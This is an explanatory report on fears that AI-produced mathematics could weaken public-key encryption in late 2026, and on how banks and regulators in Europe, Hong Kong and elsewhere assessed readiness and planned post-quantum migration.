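# How regulators, banks and technology companies prepared for AI threats to encryption in late 2026

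## Why mathematical results from AI raised concern about encryption

Public-key cryptography is a way of encrypting and signing messages with a pair of keys, one public and one secret. Banks, card companies and websites rely on it, and its security depends on mathematical problems that specialists believe are too hard for anyone to solve. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on hundreds of open problems in mathematics. None of the results was an attack on encryption, but some experts warned that a model capable of such work might also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects bank accounts. Within two months, financial regulators, security agencies, banks and technology companies were acting on that possibility.

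### What the two keys do

Older encryption uses a single secret key to lock and unlock messages, so two parties have to share it before they can communicate privately. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement by using a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key can unlock it. The owner can also use the secret key to make a digital signature, a code that anyone with the public key can check to confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

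When a customer opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate. This file contains the bank's public key and a digital signature from an organisation the browser already trusts. The browser checks the signature to tell the bank from an impostor. The two computers then use public-key methods to agree on a fresh secret key, which an ordinary one-key cipher uses to encrypt everything that follows, including the password.

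Card payments in shops also use signatures. The chip in many cards holds a secret key and signs data from the terminal, which lets the terminal confirm that the card is genuine. The bank's approval usually relies on a separate one-key code, so not every step of the payment depends on public-key cryptography. A card payment on a website depends on it in the same way as a bank login. To sign a contract, software reduces the document to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with the signer's secret key, so changing even one comma in the document makes the signature invalid.

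*AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, pointed out that public-key encryption relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take any computer too long to solve. A public key and its secret partner are mathematically related, so in principle anyone can work out the secret key from the public one. The only protection is that the calculation would take far too long. Someone who found a quick way to do it could pose as a bank, forge a signature on a contract, or read old messages they had stored. Security agencies use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for collecting encrypted data today in order to read it once the encryption can be broken.

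Most public-key cryptography in use in 2026 belongs to two families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on multiplication being hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and the gap grows enormously with the size of the numbers. An RSA key starts from two large secret primes, and their product goes into the public key, as Newsroom America explained in *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). In the common 2,048-bit version, the product has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and applies a kind of addition to it a secret number of times. The end point can be made public because nobody has published a fast way to recover the number of steps from it. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, and Bitcoin uses them for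 signatures.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. The evidence is that mathematicians have looked for a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers for about half a century, and none has published one. This is good evidence, but only that factoring is hard for the people who have tried, using the mathematics they had. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026), published on 9 September, four weeks before OpenAI's release, called the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and argued that AI might break them. If a machine can solve problems on which generations of mathematicians failed, then their failure to find a fast factoring method is weaker evidence that factoring is hard.

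### Quantum computers, and better methods for ordinary ones

Most planning for threats to encryption before 2026 concerned quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on such a machine, has existed since 1994 and also works on elliptic curves. Specialists therefore call RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography quantum-vulnerable, although engineers have yet to build a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm on real keys.

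The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and that governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035. The main standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step from one grid point to another is easy in two dimensions, but no published method does it quickly in hundreds.

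Deadlines as distant as 2035 make some sense if the danger is a quantum computer that somebody has to build, because quantum hardware improves more or less in public and outsiders can adjust their estimates as it does. A better method for breaking encryption on ordinary computers would require only an idea and equipment that anyone can rent. Outsiders would have no prototype to watch in the years beforehand, and the discoverer might keep the method secret.

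Moving to post-quantum algorithms would also protect against a new factoring method, because they don't rely on factoring or elliptic curves. But like the older algorithms, they rest on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and researchers have had less time to attack them. PYMNTS noted that AI-driven mathematics could threaten the post-quantum standards too. This is one reason some organisations use a hybrid scheme, which combines an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both.

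### What OpenAI released on 6 October

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced "a broad range of new mathematical results" from an internal model and put the papers in a public repository. Many of them came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI already sold. The company also said it was working towards releasing the model.

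The several hundred papers cover 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assessed them in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release. By their figures, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%, and 42% had a complete Lean certificate at that date. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

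The one-in-eleven figure is evidence against the more excited readings of the release, since the model made no publishable progress on most of the problems OpenAI gave it. But the low cost gives those readings some support. If a result that had eluded specialists for decades costs less than a plane ticket, anyone with access to a comparable model can afford many attempts.

None of the published papers attacked encryption that anyone was using. In *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, published in Fortune on 12 October, Roberts (2026) wrote that the papers describe no new way to hack computers and do not bring forward the day when quantum computers break today's encryption. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin with a widely read blog, listed the results that interested him most, which come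 mostly from theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and faster methods for standard tasks such as multiplying matrices. None is an attack on a cipher, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention encryption.

On 1 August, two months before the October release, OpenAI released a much smaller set of results that was more closely related to encryption. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes those results, lists lattice cryptography among the fields they cover.

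Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, found it odd that the October list included no cryptography, calling the field "conspicuous by its absence". The omission proves little, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it avoided cryptographic problems or tried some and did not disclose the outcome. Birch also repeated a claim from Aaronson's blog, attributed to unnamed sources, that AI companies had begun discreetly checking whether their newest models could break important cryptographic protocols.

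### The first warnings

The most quoted warning, "We might lose public key cryptography," came from a cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University whom Roberts did not name. The same week, The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* that the release had alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, who worried about where further progress in AI mathematics might lead.

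Roberts explained that the October papers raised concern because they showed AI could do mathematics at a level nobody had seen before. If the algorithms behind banking have flaws, someone will sooner or later use such a model to find them. OpenAI's release was evidence of how good AI had become at finding things, but not evidence that these flaws exist. There may be no fast way of factoring on ordinary computers, in which case no model could find one, however capable it was.

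A case from July weighed against that doubt. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported that one of its Claude models had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a possible post-quantum standard. According to Birch, HAWK had been through two years of expert review without the flaw being found, and its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. But HAWK was still only a candidate, and experts had studied it for two years rather than fifty. In late October Birch summarized the evidence by saying that AI had made some progress on the mathematics that matters for code-breaking, "but not yet where it matters most".

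Haseeb Qureshi of the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly took the contrary view in a post titled "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". He put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. Few banks would accept a 5% chance of losing the mechanism that authenticates their payments, and Qureshi still urged blockchains to speed up their decision-making and add a second signature system as a backup.

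Much of the early argument took place among cryptocurrency holders because blockchains are designed to make transfers irreversible, whereas banks can usually reverse fraudulent ones. According to Roberts, one Bitcoin researcher suggested that holders calmly start planning for a "bunker mode", in which they would move their funds to new, secret addresses, but others in the field thought this too drastic for the moment. Financial markets barely reacted. Roberts took this as a sign that there was still time to prepare. That may be right, but according to the same article, a thief with a working method would have every reason to hide it, so markets would probably be calm either way.

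### The November proofs

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's models. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. The proof caused alarm outside mathematics because RSA keys are made from primes. In *Нейросети подбирают ключи к банкам* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy thought any new knowledge about primes could shed light on ways to factor numbers. That may prove true, but the theorem itself doesn't provide a way to factor them, because knowing how primes are distributed doesn't reveal which two were used in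 a particular key. Mathematicians had also spent decades working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, without finding a fast factoring method.

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the determinant of a square table of numbers can be calculated efficiently using additions and multiplications, but a related quantity, the permanent, cannot, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A proof that something is hard to compute is not what an attacker needs, since breaking encryption depends on showing that a computation is easy. The proofs added to the concern because, coming so soon after the Riemann hypothesis, they suggested that AI was advancing quickly, and because VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue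 of the most famous open question in computer science.

That question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Factoring belongs to NP, since anyone can check a proposed pair of primes by multiplying them. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP would have a fast solution, at least in theory, and public-key cryptography would have no hard problems to rely on. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, an Axios article of 28 November (Basu and Sabin, 2026), warned in its opening summary that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk". That is true only if the answer is that P equals NP, and researchers overwhelmingly expect that it does not. Aaronson put the chance that P and NP are different at 96% after the November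 proofs.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography of the kind banks use, but not sufficient. A proof that P ≠ NP would guarantee that some problems in NP are hard, but factoring might not be one of them.

Aaronson's figure had stood at 97%. It fell to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how slowly any computer must solve certain problems in NP, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. RSA never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the refutation showed that a widely used hardness assumption could be false despite a long record of failed attempts to disprove it. This was arguably a better argument for caution about unproved assumptions than the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians had believed all along.

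### Aaronson's report of unpublished results

Until 25 November, the concern was about what AI might find. That day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of being "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were withholding one or more major results relevant to breaking codes. Aaronson did not name the sources, and acknowledged in the same paragraph not having seen the work or heard about it directly from anyone at a lab. Aaronson also felt much less sure what the results were, and feared that word of mouth had garbled them.

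Two days later Aaronson said he had specific information about one theoretical breakthrough, which the labs would publish soon and which would put no deployed system in imminent danger. He distinguished this more clearly from the "endless rumors" of worse, which had nothing specific behind them. He still took the rumours seriously, because earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had often proved correct, and because it would be astonishingly lucky if every protocol in use survived the arrival of superhuman AI mathematicians. The second reason is a guess about odds that may be sensible but doesn't identify a weakness in any particular system.

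According to Newsroom America, Elon Musk and others amplified the post, and it grew into a rumour that AI had found a fast way to factor numbers, which Aaronson had not written. America 2.0's website *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks the claim, rated the evidence for it "low" on 29 November because no lab had published a factoring method and nobody had shown a break of an RSA key of the size used in practice. PYMNTS also found no public evidence that AI had cracked 2,048-bit RSA.

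The public results on AI and RSA were more modest. According to Newsroom America, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, but Claude only coordinated the computing and the work involved no new algorithm. Google DeepMind researchers reported in November that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in systems with 1,024-bit RSA keys, a size that US standards ruled out for new signatures more than a decade ago.

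After the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper on lattices leaked, Aaronson (2026) identified the paper as the breakthrough in question in *Now It Can Be Told*, published on 30 November. Aaronson repeated that it posed no imminent danger, since any attack would need a quantum computer and, even then, an impractical amount of calculation. Aaronson still had only rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace" about anything more dangerous. Emmanuel Thomé, a researcher at the French institute Inria, told reporters that the companies were far from disclosing all their results. According to Kommersant, Thomé's main question was whether the world would learn of a code-breaking algorithm before somebody used it.

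On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them privately to the US government. They did not publish the details. The confirmation supports the claim by Aaronson's sources that undisclosed findings existed, but it is not evidence for the separate rumour about factoring.

### Timeline to 6 December 2026

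News coverage often did not distinguish between mathematics the companies had published, research on the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography, and findings the companies had shared only with the government.

| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July | Lattice research | Anthropic reports a weakness in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, which its designers then withdraw |
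| 1 August | Published mathematics, including lattices | OpenAI releases ten results, with lattice cryptography among the fields |
| 6 October | Published mathematics | OpenAI releases results on 372 problems, with no attack on encryption in use |
| By 10 October | Published mathematics | OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs |
| 20 November | Published mathematics | Alpöge announces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
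| 23 November | Published mathematics | Anthropic and OpenAI release proofs of VP ≠ VNP |
| 25 November | Undisclosed findings | Aaronson reports, from unnamed sources, that AI companies hold unpublished results relevant to code-breaking |
| 30 November | Lattice research | The title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper becomes public, and Aaronson sees no imminent danger in it |
| 2 December | Undisclosed findings | The US National Security Agency urges an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, in an announcement that refers to the AI companies' discoveries |
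| 5 December | Undisclosed findings | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm the discoveries and say that they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards |
| 6 December | Undisclosed findings | The technical details remain unpublished |

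## How ready banks were: surveys and deadlines in Europe, Hong Kong and elsewhere

Few banks had begun replacing their encryption when the warnings started. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps write the rules for banks, surveyed 85 of them. Only 8%, or about seven, had started carrying out a plan to move to post-quantum algorithms, Kommersant reported on 30 November, citing the Financial Times. Two thirds had no complete cryptographic inventory, a record of where an organisation uses encryption and with which algorithms, keys and suppliers. Those banks could not have listed everything they needed to replace.

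In Hong Kong, the regulator scored its banks 2.3 out of 10. Banks had been preparing for a quantum computer on official timetables that ran as far as 2035, and by most of them they were not yet late. Both results still look alarming next to the events of October and November.

### What European banks told the EBA

Twice a year the EBA sends banks a multiple-choice form, the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), and publishes the combined answers. In the spring 2026 edition, it asked how many serious cyber-attacks each bank had faced in the second half of 2025, which kinds of incident AI made the bank more vulnerable to, and about each of 19 possible uses of AI. The questions on operational risk and financial technology did not cover quantum computers or replacing encryption, so they provide no earlier figure to compare with the 8%.

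The 8% most likely comes from the autumn edition. The EBA's website dates the autumn booklet to 18 November and the accompanying statistics to 19 November. If that is the source, the banks answered before Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and the figures cannot reflect any rush that followed it. Encryption was not at the top of the agency's own agenda that month. Its summary of the autumn results, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), described banks as resilient and listed "evolving operational threats" last among its concerns, after geopolitics, government debt and the links between financial firms.

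The banks reported their own progress, so two at the same stage could give different answers. One might count a trial on a single server as the start of its migration, while the other might not. The survey also counts all banks equally, however many payments they handle. The new algorithms might soon reach a good share of customers if the seven banks that had begun were among Europe's largest, but very few if they were small.

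The real share of banks without a full inventory is more likely to be above two thirds than below. Banks have a reason to look prepared in front of a regulator, so an admission that an inventory is incomplete is more credible than a claim that it is finished. A bank may also wrongly believe that its inventory is complete because its staff have overlooked some systems.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, regularly reviews and grades them. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three quarters poor scores. The review covers computer systems and cyber security in general, so it cannot confirm the EBA's figure for inventories, but its results make it hard to believe that the banks were much better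 prepared than they had told the EBA.

A supervisor can also check part of this from outside. In *Sector-Wide Cryptographic Exposure Without CBOMs*, Ivezic (2026) argues that supervisors can count quantum-vulnerable encryption across a whole sector, and see how far the sector depends on the same suppliers, without collecting cryptographic bills of materials (CBOMs), which are machine-readable inventories of the cryptography in use. A bank's public website is easy to check because any browser that connects to it can detect which algorithms the server uses. Connections between a bank's internal systems are not visible in this way, so the supervisor still depends on what the bank reports about them.

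### How Hong Kong arrived at 2.3 out of 10

In early 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) surveyed the banks it supervises, and on 27 July, ten weeks before OpenAI's release, it published its first Quantum Preparedness Index. The four parts of the index are awareness, planning, pilots and practical preparedness (HKMA, 2026). Each part combines scores for areas such as governance, funding, staff training, inventories and testing.

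Planning scored 2.5, awareness 2.4, practical preparedness 2.3 and pilots 1.8. The plain average of the four is 2.25, so the overall score appears to weight them equally. Awareness scored barely higher than practical preparedness, which is odd because awareness is the easier of the two in most surveys of this kind. The HKMA reported that 68% of banks were at least aware of the issue and that 32% had not started. But basic awareness was enough to put a bank among the 68%, and a high awareness score on the index apparently required more.

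In their other answers, about half of the banks said they had discussed quantum computing at board level, and about half said they had no formal plan for post-quantum cryptography. About 71% had neither run nor planned a live test of the new algorithms. About a third were exploring or piloting "quantum-related initiatives", but some of these may have been projects to use quantum computers rather than defend against them.

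The HKMA's *Opening Remarks at FiNETech8 on "Navigating Quantum Duality"* (2026), a speech given at the launch, defines a score of 10, the top of the scale, as the level of readiness that the regulator believes Hong Kong's banks should reach by 2030. A 10 would not necessarily mean that banks had replaced every vulnerable algorithm. The score has to rise by nearly two points a year to reach 10 by 2030. The HKMA offered banks help rather than penalties, through a series of workshops and a toolkit for planning the migration, which it is developing with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It also sent banks a circular on the day of the launch, repeating that around half of them had no structured plan for upgrading their encryption.

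These numbers cannot show whether banks in Hong Kong or Europe were better prepared. The HKMA measured how far banks had got on many separate tasks, while the EBA's 8% is the share of banks that had passed one particular point. A sector could score 2.3 on the Hong Kong index if no bank had begun to migrate, or if a few had nearly finished and the rest had done little or nothing.

Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, surveyed 60 financial institutions. Most recognised the risk from quantum computers but few had made concrete plans, according to Deloitte's *Post quantum readiness for Swiss financial institutions*. FINMA recommends that the board of directors approve a strategy with milestones, priorities and a target date for completing the migration. Without a board-approved date, the work is easy to postpone because it takes years and produces nothing that customers can see.

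### The deadlines, and whom they bind

Banks had several official timetables to choose from before December 2026. A group of cyber security experts from the G7 countries wrote the one specifically for finance, which KPMG (2026) dates to January 2026.

| Who set the dates | Dates | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | 2028: find vulnerable systems and write a plan. 2031: replace the most important ones. 2035: finish | Nobody. It is guidance, mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure |
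| EU member states' joint roadmap, June 2025 | End of 2026: start. End of 2030: finish high-risk uses. End of 2035: finish as much of the rest as feasible | Nobody directly. It is a recommendation to national governments |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group, January 2026 | 2035: finish | Nobody. It is a proposal to financial authorities and firms |
| US executive order 14412, June 2026 | 2030: new algorithms for agreeing keys. 2031: new algorithms for signatures. 2035: finish | US federal agencies |
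| HKMA, July 2026 | 2030: a score of 10 | Hong Kong's banks, as a supervisor's target and not a legal rule |

None of these dates by itself legally binds a private bank. An executive order instructs US government agencies, but it may affect banks indirectly because many suppliers sell the same products to both. The National Security Agency, which sets encryption rules for US military and intelligence systems, announced its own measures on 1 October. The group responsible for the EU timetable collected feedback on it in its first months, until 29 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

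EU banks are also bound by the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 but sets no deadline for changing encryption. Its detailed rules require banks to provide for changing their encryption when code-breaking advances. This would cover a discovery by an AI model as well as a quantum computer. The rules also require a register of the certificates that a bank's most important systems use. This register is only part of a cryptographic inventory, which may be why so many banks could lack a full inventory without obviously breaking the law.

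All the dates in the table concern quantum computers and were set before OpenAI's October release. The British timetable gives organisations until 2028 to find their vulnerable systems, so a bank without a full inventory in November 2026 still had about two years to complete one. Most banks in the EBA survey were roughly as far along as the official guidance implied they should be, but that is little reassurance if the guidance assumed the wrong kind of threat.

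The sequence of the steps depends on the same assumption. The US order puts keys a year ahead of signatures, probably because "harvest now, decrypt later" already threatens any secret that has to last ten years. An attacker can't forge signatures until they can break the algorithm, and everyone may have switched by then if quantum hardware gives enough warning. If a method for ordinary computers arrived without that warning, forged signatures would be a danger from the first day, and a bank that had replaced only its method of agreeing keys would have no defence against them.

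The timetables had started to look too slow even for the threat from quantum computers. In October 2025 the Global Financial Markets Association (2025), an industry body, warned its members that the timelines were "tighter than many suspect". KPMG cited 2025 research from Google suggesting that breaking one of the most widely used encryption standards would take significantly less computing power than specialists had thought. KPMG also told banks that leaving the work until later in the decade would make it harder and more expensive. By early December 2026 the US standards agency NIST was planning a new timeline.

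### What regulators outside the UK did next

The ECB took the most visible steps, starting before October. In May it told banks to fix weaknesses in their technology faster because of AI (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). The concern then was that attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws in software, not anything to do with mathematics.

On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. According to *The ECB's AI Cybersecurity Letter to Banks Is Also a Quantum Announcement* (2026), the ECB had not published a letter of this kind since March 2022. Buch told the banks to assess the threat from AI without delay and to submit an action plan by 31 October, with a budget, a timetable and a named person responsible for each part. She also told them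 to start adopting post-quantum cryptography now, and promised a separate letter about quantum risk. Banks submit the plans to their supervisors, so outsiders cannot tell how many deal with encryption.

By early December the ECB was preparing another letter, this time about encryption. The Greek business site Sofokleousin, citing the Financial Times, reported on 4 December that the ECB would ask the largest banks' managements for specific evidence of their readiness and press them to move faster (*Συναγερμός στις ευρωπαϊκές τράπεζες για την κρυπτογράφηση*, 2026). The ECB had not yet sent the letter, and neither its text nor any deadline was public.

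There is little evidence that this was a reaction to the mathematical results of October and November. The ECB had promised a letter on quantum risk in July, before those results. Sofokleousin's stated concerns are future quantum computers and AI's ability to find weaknesses in software, not an AI-discovered shortcut through the mathematics of encryption. Recent events may still have affected the timing, since supervisors read each other's announcements and the Bank of England had told British lenders on 2 December to move as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

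Banks have good reason to follow a letter from the ECB even though it is not a law, because the ECB also grades them and can require a bank with a poor grade to hold more capital. This gives the planned letter more force than the G7's 2035 goal, even though the letter had no publicly known target date in early December.

American banks had less direction from their own supervisors, at least in the first half of the year. Pape noted at the end of May that US regulators had set no formal expectations on AI and cyber risk, and the June executive order was addressed to federal agencies. Some of the largest American banks may still have to answer the ECB's questions, because the ECB supervises their euro-area subsidiaries.

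The Boston Consulting Group estimated that a faster schedule could raise banks' costs worldwide to $25 billion, and that keeping to the existing schedule would cost less, Sofokleousin reported. A bank that doubts the threat from AI therefore has a financial reason to keep to the existing schedule until its supervisor insists on a faster one.

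## How a bank replaces its encryption, and what cryptographic agility requires

Banks have changed their encryption several times since the 1970s, slowly each time. NIST approved the AES cipher in 2001 to replace an older one, Triple DES, but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST guide (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), cites this 23-year changeover as a lesson for the next one. That changeover involved a single algorithm, while migration to post-quantum cryptography affects every public-key algorithm a bank uses, including those in its customers' phones and in software from other companies.

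Two more guides are written for finance, one from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and one from FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Both match NIST's guidance on most of the work but differ from it on where to begin.

### Finding the encryption and ranking it

A bank starts with its cryptographic inventory. The BIS paper *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) recommends running automated tools that search servers, programs and cloud services for the algorithms in use. Staff then check by hand whatever the tools cannot scan, usually the oldest systems. For each entry, the bank also needs to know whether its own programmers or a supplier can change the algorithm, or whether nobody can because it is fixed in a chip.

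The search is hard because few institutions kept track of algorithms that they expected to last for decades, according to FS-ISAC's *Building Cryptographic Agility in the Financial Sector* (2024). Programmers often wrote a particular algorithm and key length directly into an application, so changing either means rewriting and retesting the whole program. Suppliers' software contains encryption that the customer may not know about. This partly explains why two thirds of the banks in the EBA's survey had no complete inventory.

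The bank then ranks the systems it has found by how long their data must stay secret and how much else depends on them. Some financial records need protection for decades and others for only a few years. A server that issues certificates to the bank's other computers may hold no customer data, but it belongs near the top because they all rely on it.

The guides differ on which systems to change first. Auer and colleagues would begin with the highest priorities, or with systems for which well-tested replacements exist. FS-ISAC would begin with non-critical systems and move to critical ones after some practice, although its own example is a credit union that starts with its mobile banking service. Starting with non-critical systems makes sense if the main danger is a botched upgrade that locks customers out, but less sense if the old encryption might fail soon, because the bank would have spent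 its first year protecting the systems that mattered least. A bank can combine the two approaches by running trials on minor systems while it orders equipment for the major ones.

### The planning rule

Mosca's theorem, which appears in FS-ISAC's *The Timeline for Post Quantum Cryptographic Migration* (2025), is the usual test of whether a bank has enough time to migrate. Data is exposed if the number of years it must stay secret plus the number of years the migration will take is greater than the number of years until the encryption fails.

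Suppose a bank's loan files must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 years, and the old encryption fails in 12. The bank sends its last file under the old encryption at the end of year 5, and that file must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who kept a copy can read it from year 12. A file sent today is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 10. The files at risk are those sent between year 2 and year 5, so the bank could avoid all exposure by finishing the migration in 2 years.

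Banks could base Z on surveys of quantum specialists. In a 2024 survey cited by Auer and colleagues, 27% expected a quantum computer capable of breaking public-key cryptography within 10 years, and half expected one within 15. These are guesses, but banks don't have even guesses for when AI might find a way to break this cryptography on ordinary computers. The table keeps X at 10 and Y at 5 and changes only Z.

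| Years until the encryption fails (Z) | Years in which outsiders can read data that should still be secret | Years in which the bank still uses the broken encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 |

If a bank thinks there is a 90% chance that Z is 12 and a 10% chance that it is 2, its average exposure is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13, or 4 years. The small chance of an early failure adds only one year to the average, so the average understates how serious that failure would be. If Z is 2, the bank would have live services on broken encryption for three years, and it would have to shut them down or accept the fraud.

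A faster migration helps in both cases, but it cannot protect data that has already been copied. If Z is 2, a bank that replaced all its encryption overnight would still leave the files it sent the day before exposed for eight years. The only remedy for copied files is to make the data in them useless. A bank can change passwords and card numbers, but it cannot change a customer's medical history in an insurance file.

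The rule is also based on the assumption that the new encryption will never be broken. This was a reasonable simplification when the only danger was a quantum computer, which the new algorithms are supposed to resist. But if AI can find weaknesses in any kind of mathematics, the new encryption also has a Z, the time until it is broken, and nobody knows how long that is. The rule is still a good way to rank systems against each other, but this uncertainty makes it a poor way to set a completion date.

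### Why signatures need a separate calculation

"Harvest now, decrypt later" does not work on signatures. A login signature only has to resist forgery at the moment the bank checks it, so an attacker who learns to forge signatures in year 12 gains nothing by forging a login from year 1. X is therefore zero for logins, and the bank is at risk only if Y is greater than Z. If Y is 5 years and Z is 12, the bank has seven years to spare, but if Z is 2, a forger could pose as the bank or its customers for three years.

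Contracts last longer, and a 25-year mortgage signed digitally today will still be running in year 12, when a forger could produce a second version with a different interest rate and an equally valid-looking signature. Auer and colleagues suggest that banks sign such contracts again, or add a countersignature, with a post-quantum algorithm. A bank can do this any time before the old signatures fail, but it can never recall an encrypted file that somebody has copied. The deadline for a contract is therefore Z, however long the contract has to run. Longer terms only mean that the bank has more old contracts to sign again by then.

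The third calculation compares a device's service life with how long its signature algorithm will stay secure. A cash machine may check the signature on each software update with a public key that the manufacturer built into it. Barker and colleagues point out that nobody can update the part of a device's start-up code that holds such a key, so the signature algorithm has to last as long as the device. If a machine has a service life of 15 years and its signature algorithm fails in year 12, the bank cannot trust any update in the last three years. A bank that buys such machines this year is therefore committing to their signature algorithm for 15 years, regardless of its migration plan.

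### Testing hybrid schemes

A bank tries the new algorithms in a separate copy of its systems before changing a live service. Many banks will test a hybrid scheme first. For example, two computers can agree on a secret key by running both an elliptic-curve method and a post-quantum method and combining the results into one key, which is as strong as the stronger of the two methods.

Governments disagree about whether hybrids of new and older algorithms are worthwhile. According to Auer and colleagues, the German and French security agencies want post-quantum algorithms used only in hybrids where possible. NIST permits hybrids but does not consider them necessary because it trusts its own evaluation of the new algorithms. The US National Security Agency does not require them either, because it believes they increase the risk of programming errors and may prolong the transition. Barker and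 colleagues add that a hybrid can force a second migration later, when regulators disallow the older algorithm.

These were fair arguments in 2025, but the events of 2026 strengthen the case for hybrids. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before an AI model found its weakness, and a single discovery is less likely to break two unrelated algorithms than one. The usual pairing would lose this advantage if a large quantum computer were built, because the computer would break the elliptic-curve half and leave only the lattice half as protection.

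A pair of post-quantum algorithms from different branches of mathematics would not have that weakness, and Barker and colleagues report that some standards bodies are considering such pairs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also encourages hybrids that combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations in its November report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

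Hybrids work in practice, at least on a small scale. In Project Leap, which began in 2023, the BIS, the Bank of France and the German Bundesbank built a hybrid connection between the two central banks and sent payment messages across it. This was an easy case because it involved one link between two willing partners, whereas a commercial bank has thousands of partners, some of whom will be slow to respond.

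### A mobile banking login with larger keys

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server first agree on a shared secret key. The server then sends its certificate and a second one that authenticates the organisation that issued the first. Finally, the server signs the messages exchanged so far to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Each certificate contains one public key and one signature, so the server sends two public keys and three signatures, in addition to the messages that set up the shared key.

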